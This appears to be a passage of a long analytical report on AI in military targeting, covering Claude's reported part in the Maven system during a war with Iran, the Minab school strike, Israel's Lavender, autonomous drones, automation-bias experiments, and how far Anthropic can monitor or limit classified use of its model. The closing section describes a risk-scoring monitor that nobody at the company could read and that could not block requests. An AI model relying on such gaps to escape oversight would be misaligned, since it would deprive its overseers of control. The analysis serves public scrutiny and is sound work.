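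A week later the Post repeated the claim in a story that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. This time the paper credited Maven alone with the suggestions, coordinates and ranking, and described Maven's American version as powered "in part" by Claude. The change may be just editing, but neither story identifies which component produced the list, and a source who watched targets appear on a screen might not know.

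Other newspapers reported overlapping uses. Olson (2026), *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list as "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean proposing a building for attack, or only working out what a building is. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system also recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. That account also describes the whole system, not Claude in particular.

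The clearest statement on the other side is in Defense One, which describes Claude as an interface that does not directly recommend targets. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a longer version of the same analysis by the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi, credits the description of Claude's role to The Economist's Shashank Joshi. Carchidi adds that Claude coordinates the other modules "in some unspecified manner", and calls his own picture of Maven "somewhat speculative". He also argues that Maven could work without Claude because its data fusion and damage assessment are older than language models. This shows that Maven could have produced target lists without Claude, but not that it did.

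Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and people who knew parts of the bombing campaign. He reported that Claude quickly scans and summarises documents and passes the results to Maven, which can suggest targets. Central Command has given the most general account. Admiral Cooper said that people make the final decisions and that AI tools sift the data in seconds.

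| Account | Who is speaking | What they could know | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Two unnamed people familiar with Maven | Probably what the system produced, perhaps not which component produced it | Belongs to a system that suggested, located and ranked targets |
| Defense One | An outside analyst who relied on another journalist | Published material | An interface that gives no direct recommendations |
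| Albergotti | Former officials and people who knew parts of the campaign | Normal practice and some current details | Scans and summarises documents |
| Central Command | The admiral who ran the campaign | Nearly everything, with a strong interest in defending it | Not named; people make the final decisions |

All four accounts can be true at once. Suppose Claude reads several thousand intelligence reports and extracts every mention of a missile site. Other software in Maven matches those mentions with the target database, scores the sites against the commander's priorities and displays a ranked list with coordinates. An officer then approves the entries. In that case, the Post's sources would have seen Maven, which includes Claude, suggesting targets. Carchidi would be right that Claude made no direct recommendation, and Cooper would be right that a person decided.

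The accounts conflict if an officer typed a question such as "which launch sites should we hit first?" and Claude composed the ranked answer. Calling Claude an interface does not rule this out, because an interface that answers questions about targets can easily recommend some. Only a record of the questions and answers could show whether this happened, and Palantir and the Pentagon are the most likely to have one. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs".

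Cooper's statement concerns only the last act before a strike, so it could be true whether staff chose every target themselves or accepted Maven's list unchanged. According to the Post, software supplied the options and put them in order. Under the options test, that counts as AI-directed targeting unless people had set narrow criteria beforehand.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. The time available to check each target depended on how many teams worked in parallel. One team handling all 1,000 in sequence would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes. The total alone is therefore not enough to support the inference, which critics often make, that nobody could have checked the targets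 properly.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of teams. The pace looks slower over a longer period. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, counts more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

| Work and time available | One team in sequence | Twenty teams in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds each | 29 minutes each |
| The same 1,000 in the 48 hours before the attack | 2.9 minutes each | 58 minutes each |
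| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4.2 minutes each | 84 minutes each |

The main weakness of the inference is that the first day's strikes were decided on before that day. Staff normally schedule missions about two days ahead. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran, and the Israeli army said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists. Albergotti's sources said reviewers check each planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A building that a lawyer cleared in January and a reviewer checked again on February 27 would have received far more than 86 seconds of attention, even if missiles were launched every 86 seconds.

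The calculation is more useful for targets found after the bombing started, because nobody could have vetted those in advance, but published figures do not separate them from planned targets. The result is also more worrying if one person approved every target. The former official said that a three-star commander usually gives approval, and that commander could not divide the work among twenty teams without delegating it.

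Several reports suggest that much of the vetting done before the war was not recent, which makes it less reassuring. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets might not have received updated vetting, and another said that staff had added hundreds of locations in the last weeks. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target software displayed alerts when information needed to be verified again, and that commanders in a hurry set these aside. Analysts updated mobile and more dangerous targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. One of CNN's sources called the information "obviously old."

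In earlier conflicts, preparing a proposed target list, including checking whether each target served the campaign's objectives, could take hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review who spoke to Bloomberg, Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes before the attack on Iran. This is better evidence of haste than dividing 24 hours by 1,000, because it concerns the checking itself, but it does not give a time for any single target.

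### The school in Minab

On the war's first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images that the Post examined show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017.

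The school was on the American target list. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the list described the building as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the missiles had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, gives each a number and assigns an agency to keep its record current. For Minab, that was probably either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in another intelligence system that was not connected to the main target database. Later reviews of the building did not correct the database, so the officers preparing strikes in 2026 still had a record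 of a military site.

Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one after cuts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered, according to CNN's sources. No member of such a team reviewed the site before the attack, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg.

Early explanations blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti's sources attributed the error to the analysts who compiled the lists. They argued that software might have prevented it, because comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, would have revealed the school. RUSI also called it a human error, but thought AI tools had almost certainly helped with the tracking, the modelling or the choice of weapon. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compared it with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a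 medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

Those cases show that armed forces can make this kind of mistake without a language model, but they don't rule out a role for AI in this one, and later reporting complicates the early verdict. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three causes: flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but it had not done so. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

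Palantir and the investigators can both be right. No public evidence suggests that Maven malfunctioned or that it picked out the school, and none connects Claude with the school's record. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that somebody had done a check. That would be an unusual form of automation bias, which usually means trusting what a machine reports. A supplier could truthfully say that its product only assists and still contribute to such an error if users believe the product does more than it does.

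After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might rule it out. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. This supports the argument that software could have caught the mistake, but it also means that Maven had not been set up to make such checks before the war. Defense One argues instead that Maven let the staff move from a list to a strike faster than people could verify the steps. Both explanations fit the evidence. A check for stale records might have saved the school however fast the campaign moved, and a slower campaign would have given analysts more time to get to the fixed sites they had put off.

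According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, the investigators' report was still secret in mid-October, and advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that it would not appear before the November elections. The report's findings are known from officials who spoke anonymously. A UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the body the mission reported to.

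Estimates of the death toll vary, and most of the variation comes from Iranian sources. The most detailed count is the Minab prosecutor's from April, reported in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

| Count | Dead |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, first days (The Decoder) | 165 |
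| Iranian state media, by March 11 (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | At least 175 |
| Minab prosecutor, April (DeCamp) | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, cited in July (Aydogan) | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Bloomberg, October (The Straits Times) | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

The prosecutor's figure is probably closer to the true number than the totals from state media, because it is itemised, came after the rescue work had ended, and nearly matches Bloomberg's. But it too comes from an Iranian official, and foreign reporters had almost no access to the area in the first days.

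### Lavender and The Gospel

Israel's reported systems in Gaza raise the question of AI-directed targeting more sharply, because the reports concern lists of people as well as sites. According to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, +972 Magazine and The Guardian reported on two of these systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which generate and rank targets for a human to approve.

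Responsible Statecraft writes that Israeli forces used Lavender to target alleged militants and largely ignored its 10 percent false positive rate. Brianna Rosen, a researcher at Oxford, told the magazine that significant civilian harm occurs even with a human fully in the loop, because the human reviews are "essentially perfunctory". If she is right about Gaza, the strikes there would pass the last-act test but fail the real-choice test.

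"10 percent false positives" can describe two very different error rates. It probably means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, so a list of 1,000 names would have about 100 wrong ones. In statistics, though, a false-positive rate usually means the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly marks, and screening a million of them at 10 percent would produce 100,000 wrong names. Even one wrong name in ten would be a very high error rate for a list that officers approved with little review, and that rate leaves out the relatives and neighbours whom a strike on a correctly identified person might kill.

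The Israeli army rejects this description. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines sources and uses them to score people can produce a ranked list of names. The factual question is whether officers built a separate case on each person from the original intelligence, which would make Lavender a research tool, or started from its names and looked for a reason to refuse, which would mean it was nominating targets. The public evidence on this consists of journalists' reporting and a denial from the army, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

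A former army chief of staff said that one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, where the army had previously found about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew. At that rate, one team working around the clock would have a little over 14 minutes for each target, compared with about a week before. More targets do not automatically mean less review, since an army can hire more reviewers, but keeping the same time for each target would have required hundreds of times as many people.

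### Drones that choose their own targets

All these systems put a person between the software and the weapon. But on July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without a pilot. It missed its probable target, the propane tanks at a petrol station, hit a wall and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. Kramer reported in The New York Times in August, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that the software chose the exact target once it was nearby.

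The evidence is better than in most such cases because investigators had the wreckage. The drones in this group carried cameras but no antennas for an operator to control them. They also carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial Nvidia computer. Ukrainian officials said that it was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from the newspaper's photographs, but the description of the code depends on Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

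Fully autonomous drones had reportedly killed people two years earlier. Ukrainian manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has confirmed that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays a New Scientist report and describes the mission as a one-off test. Kokhanovskyy said of the result, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes this remark in arguing for a treaty.

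The software had different amounts of choice in the two cases. At Bakhmut, people chose an area and the machines attacked what they found there. At Zaporizhzhia, on Kramer's account, people chose a petrol station and the machine chose an object within it. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one named station are a specific target group in the Pentagon's sense, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. But the operators apparently did not know which object the drone would strike or who would be near it. They had also trained it to attack a category of object, and nobody could call it back.

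On most drones with AI on board, an operator finds and marks a target and the software takes over for the last seconds, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both sides use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a person decides whether to use the guidance. Several Ukrainian drone companies told Air Force Times that they leave the final decision to strike to people. One executive said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

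A drone with last-mile autonomy and one that picks its own target can look identical from outside, with the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in what the operator did before launch. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could tell the difference only because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted.

None of this required a contract with a leading AI company. The drone's software was a narrow program for recognising objects, running on an Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do. Commercial language models can still help people write such software. In September Anthropic reported that freelance developers in Russia had misused Claude while working on a swarm of autonomous kamikaze drones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and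 weapons*.

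## What experiments and exercises show about people who act on AI recommendations

AI companies can describe their models as only assisting as long as the people who receive the recommendations can spot and overrule bad ones. Field reports from Iran and Gaza give little idea of how often that happens, because reporters hear about strikes but seldom about rejected target nominations. Exercises and laboratory studies offer more direct evidence. In the exercises, military staff use AI tools on realistic problems, but the organisers have mostly measured speed. Laboratory researchers have counted mistakes, but mostly those made by students and volunteers looking at pictures.

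### Scarlet Dragon

The best-known American figure on AI and targeting comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to the U.S. Department of War, the series began as a tabletop exercise in 2020 and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers use the Maven Smart System to find possible targets, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest and assign them to units. They start with simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

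*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise. It reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history.

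The 20-person figure measures only staffing. Probasco was studying how the Army got the software built, and she left out operational details because units still use the software, so it is unclear what kind of performance the 20 people matched. The comparison also sets an exercise against a war. Iraqi forces in 2003 moved and hid, and a wrong choice could kill someone, whereas the organisers of an exercise presumably know where the practice targets are. Neither Probasco nor CSIS, which repeats the comparison, reports how many nominations were wrong or how many the soldiers rejected.

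Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people made those decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. If two of them had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds.

Probasco reports some evidence that soldiers overrule the software. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. So soldiers will reject a tool that is visibly failing. A single wrong entry from a tool that is usually right is harder to notice, and there is no public evidence from the exercises on whether soldiers catch such errors.

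### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more numbers from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies build planning tools that military battle managers try out in Las Vegas. Most of the results concern "courses of action", which are plans for using particular aircraft, weapons and supporting forces.

| Experiment | Staff without AI | With AI tools |
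|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Baseline | Seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48 percent of plans valid | Under a minute; 97 percent valid for the best tool |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures published | No figures published |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain in speed for DASH-2. A general on the project told reporters that the software's mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations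 from 70 percent to more than 90. The developers had only two weeks, so the error rate is a poor guide to how a finished product would perform.

The volume of output may matter more. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 were not, and a reviewer checking all 6,000 within the hour would have had 0.6 seconds for each. The software's ranking would therefore determine which few plans staff considered.

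The 97 percent result in DASH-3 needs more caveats than the headlines gave it. It belongs to the best of several tools and is compared with the usual human result. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, explained that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, along with about 20 pages of new documents. Operators forgot some of this material, but the software did not. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the data beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can execute.

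The result is still impressive, but it bears only indirectly on the choice of targets. In DASH-2, for example, someone had already identified the target, and the software picked a weapon for it. A tool that is excellent at working out how to hit a building may not help at all in determining whether the building is a school.

The Air Force has not published how often operators changed or rejected a plan. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes a lieutenant who began DASH-3 as a sceptic and came to trust the tools. She called some of their plans "80% solutions". Her trust may have been justified, but an operator used to good plans may also check the next one less carefully, and only a count of missed errors would show this. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that researchers analysed the operators' workload at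 the latest experiment. Henley's longer account under the same title mentions live measurements of each trial but gives no figures for errors or overrides.

### Automation bias among the public and cadets

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment.

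*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether the plane belonged to their own side or an enemy's. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change the answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

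People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those with moderate knowledge and 16 percent among those who knew most. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure influence, not harm. The differences between the groups suggest that a short introduction to AI could make a new user more trusting at first, and more cautious only later.

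Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18 percent for the other group.

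Better military training may explain part of this difference, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the comparison group got 52 percent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

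The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a good sign, since officers should trust a proven system more. But the researchers had made up the descriptions, and the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer's trust in a system can therefore depend on what a supplier or a superior has said about it.

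The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 44 percent figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It was calculated from 516 trials, about as many as 236 cadets would produce if every easier round with AI advice were counted.

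### When people cannot check the answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

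When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67 percent of the time in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers 65 percent of the time when a machine only displayed its verdict in a text box, and 68 percent of the time when the robot was an animated humanoid.

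These rates are far above the cadets' 8 percent, partly because the studies counted different rounds. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the machine disagreed with the person. The West Point estimate covers every easier round with wrong advice, including those in which the cadet had already made the same mistake. The rest of the difference probably arises because a cadet could compare the wing in the picture with the wing in the guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown symbol. Those who changed their answer had been less sure of their first one, with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs.

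An analyst who looks at a box around a truck is in much the same position as the cadet, while an officer who reads a model's summary of forty reports, without time to open them, is closer to Holbrook's participants. If so, the studies support the companies' claim more strongly for detection than for synthesis, which is the main use of language models in targeting.

Advice can also change moral judgments, which people can't check against a guide. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets (48 percent)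 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect. The experiment gives reason to doubt that leaving the proportionality decision to a human will keep it independent of the software.

### People who reject or verify AI advice

Other studies have found people less compliant. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students judged recommendations about computer security threats and disagreed more often when the recommendation came from an AI. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants verified an AI's help in 59 percent of 392 trials, rejected it in 29 percent and handed over the whole decision in only 12 percent. Even when they trusted the system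 highly, they kept control in 79 percent of trials.

These people could easily check the AI's recommendations. A targeting officer may have the same option but no time to use it, so measures of whether people want to check are a poor guide to whether a cell with hundreds of target folders waiting will do so.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, yet overall gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. The most accurate arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and let people decide the rest after seeing its prediction.

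In targeting, that arrangement would be AI-directed for every high-confidence case, and the ICRC's reading of the law would rule it out. A commander could still use part of the idea and give reviewers more time for uncertain entries. The risk is that wrong entries that look certain would get the least attention, and the old record listing the school in Minab as a military site might be such an entry.

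### Explanations, time and the order of work

A written explanation can make matters worse by persuading people to accept an AI's recommendation without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 73 percent of the time when it was wrong and 77 percent when it was right. Experienced users did better, switching 37 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and 51 percent when it was right.

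Language models easily write fluent reasons. An officer who sees a short reason beside every building on a target list may feel better informed without being any better at finding buildings that were listed by mistake. Expertise does not remove the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

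The evidence on time pressure is limited. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. The experiment also didn't compare seconds with minutes, which is the comparison that matters for a strike list.

Tiredness is another concern in a long campaign. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examines how people detect undersea threats with software that marks possible ones. The markings did not improve detection when participants were alert, but performance with them held up as participants grew tired. Tired participants were more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying because confident people are less likely to change their minds.

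The most promising remedies get people to think for themselves before they rely on the AI's answer. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think harder reduced their reliance on bad advice. Such measures include requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's answer appears, or showing the answer only on request. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who concluded that the best designs get people to verify the output independently.

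The main laboratory studies already had one of these safeguards, because the cadets and Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer before they received advice. With a target list, the officer sees the machine's nomination first and then looks for a reason to doubt it. Real reviewers may therefore defer more than the participants in these studies did.

A targeting cell could use the laboratory procedure by hiding the software's label for an object until an analyst has looked at the picture. This would sacrifice some of the speed that armed forces buy the software for, so a commander might do it only for targets in towns. None of these studies tested whether ranking the recommendations affects how often reviewers correct them, or whether reviewers catch more errors if they must write a reason for each approval. Written reasons would probably help if officers had to draw them from the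 original reports, but would be of little use if the same model drafted them.

### A list of 1,000 targets

Suppose software produces a list of 1,000 targets and 90 percent of them are correct, which leaves 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of the errors removes 30 wrong targets and leaves 70 on the list. The table shows how the result changes with the catch rate, assuming the reviewer never removes a correct target.

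| Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong targets removed | Wrong targets approved | Share of the approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 7.2% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

If reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong targets, which is an assumption, the list improves only from 90 percent correct to about 93 percent, even though a person has approved every entry. The novices who read text explanations resisted wrong advice 27 percent of the time, which would leave 73 of every 100 wrong targets on the list. The experienced users resisted it 63 percent of the time, which would leave 37. Both groups had first made their own choice, and nobody has published a catch rate for a real targeting cell.

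A second reviewer with the same catch rate would cut the 70 to 49, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If both read the same summary and it omits the clinic next door, neither will catch the error, nor would a third reader. Someone has to open the reports behind the summary to find it. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a cell of 20 people who did nothing else.

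More accurate software might make reviewers worse at catching its errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The more accurate machine can still be the safer choice, because a list of 1,000 entries that is 95 percent correct has 50 wrong ones, fewer than the 70 in the first example even if reviewers catch none of them.

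The gain disappears if the list grows to 2,000 targets, because at 95 percent accuracy 100 entries are again wrong. Comparing the error rates of people and machines therefore does not settle the argument over AI in targeting. A staff that finds 100 targets without AI and is right about 90 percent of them makes ten mistakes, while a system with the same accuracy that finds 1,000 makes 100. One wrong entry may also be an empty field and another an apartment block, so the catch rate matters most for places where civilians are.

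### From the laboratory to the targeting cell

Real targeting has protections that the experiments lacked. Several people work on a planned target over days or weeks, a board checks it against the law, and the people involved have trained for the work. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble military procedures for identifying threats. The West Point cadets are closer to the real users, but most were about 22 years old and had never run a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers.

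In other ways, the experiments may understate how readily people defer to AI in real operations. Participants received wrong advice about half the time, whereas most entries in a real targeting cell are probably right, which makes it easier to stop checking. The volunteers also had no commander waiting for the list. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers and not with the operator's psychology. They make a similar argument about Gaza, where they think early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and the real issue was the level of confidence commanders accepted.

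The West Point test also did not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after an adviser had given advice. The reported error over the school in Minab was of this kind, since some staff had expected Maven to warn them about outdated information. An experiment on whether officers accept wrong alerts cannot predict what they will do when they receive no alert.

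Accidents show that people in combat sometimes trust automated systems that are wrong and sometimes reject ones that are right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two incidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence batteries contributed to three deaths after the system misidentified aircraft. The crews customarily relied on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. A rule that made officers overrule machines more often would have helped in 2003 but would not have prevented the attack on the airliner.

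The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make, because the 18th Airborne Corps already holds the Scarlet Dragon exercise three times a year with the software and soldiers in place. The organisers could put known errors into the target lists, such as a clinic still recorded as a military site, and count how many the staff remove at different speeds. They could also give the same lists to staff working without Maven for comparison.

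## How companies enforce limits, and how much they can see

The Army could test its reviewers by planting errors in a target list, but the companies that supply the models could not, because they generally do not see the lists. To hold the Pentagon to a limit, a company has to know when someone has crossed it and have some way to respond. Its six main controls are refusals trained into the model, classifiers that sort requests, cloud hosting, cleared staff on site, control of updates, and the right to end the contract.

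### What Anthropic could see and change

The best evidence on any company's access comes from Anthropic's California lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin's August order for the Northern District of California says Anthropic could not read staff prompts, alter the model or shut it down once Claude Gov, its model for national security users, was running on the department's systems. The company's only role in deployment was to hand the model to the department or a main contractor.

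Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not block requests or affect the model's behaviour. In the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic can detect activity it considers harmful as it happens and sometimes intervene. On the classified side, there may therefore be a record of risky-looking prompts that Anthropic cannot open, even if the prompts broke its rules.

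These findings rest largely on sworn statements from Anthropic, which had reason to stress how little it controlled because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. In February, when the company was publicly defending its limits, people gave different accounts of its access. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes one source who doubted Anthropic's claim to see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. Another source said the company did have visibility and was confident that users followed its policies.

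The version in the court record is stronger because the government knew the same systems, had strong reason to object, and offered no evidence against it. The February accounts could still be partly right if Anthropic heard about some uses from Palantir or from its customers, since Lin found only that Anthropic had no "direct visibility".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since described the same lack of visibility. In an interview published in June 2026, Bloomberg asked him whether Claude had played a role in the strike on the school in Minab (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here".

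Amodei could rule out a violation without knowing what Claude had done because Anthropic's limit concerns weapons that act with no human involvement, and a person presumably approved a missile strike on a building on a target list. His answer would have been the same if Claude had summarised the outdated record of the school or ranked the building first, though no public evidence suggests that it did either. Almost nothing a language model does in preparing a target list could break this limit, so Anthropic hardly needs to check what the model did before saying that nobody broke it.

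The Pentagon could reply that a missile manufacturer does not see the targets either, and that a supplier that could see live operations would be a security risk. Both points are fair, but a company that sells a general-purpose model, unlike a missile manufacturer, learns what its product is for only from how people use it.

### Trained refusals

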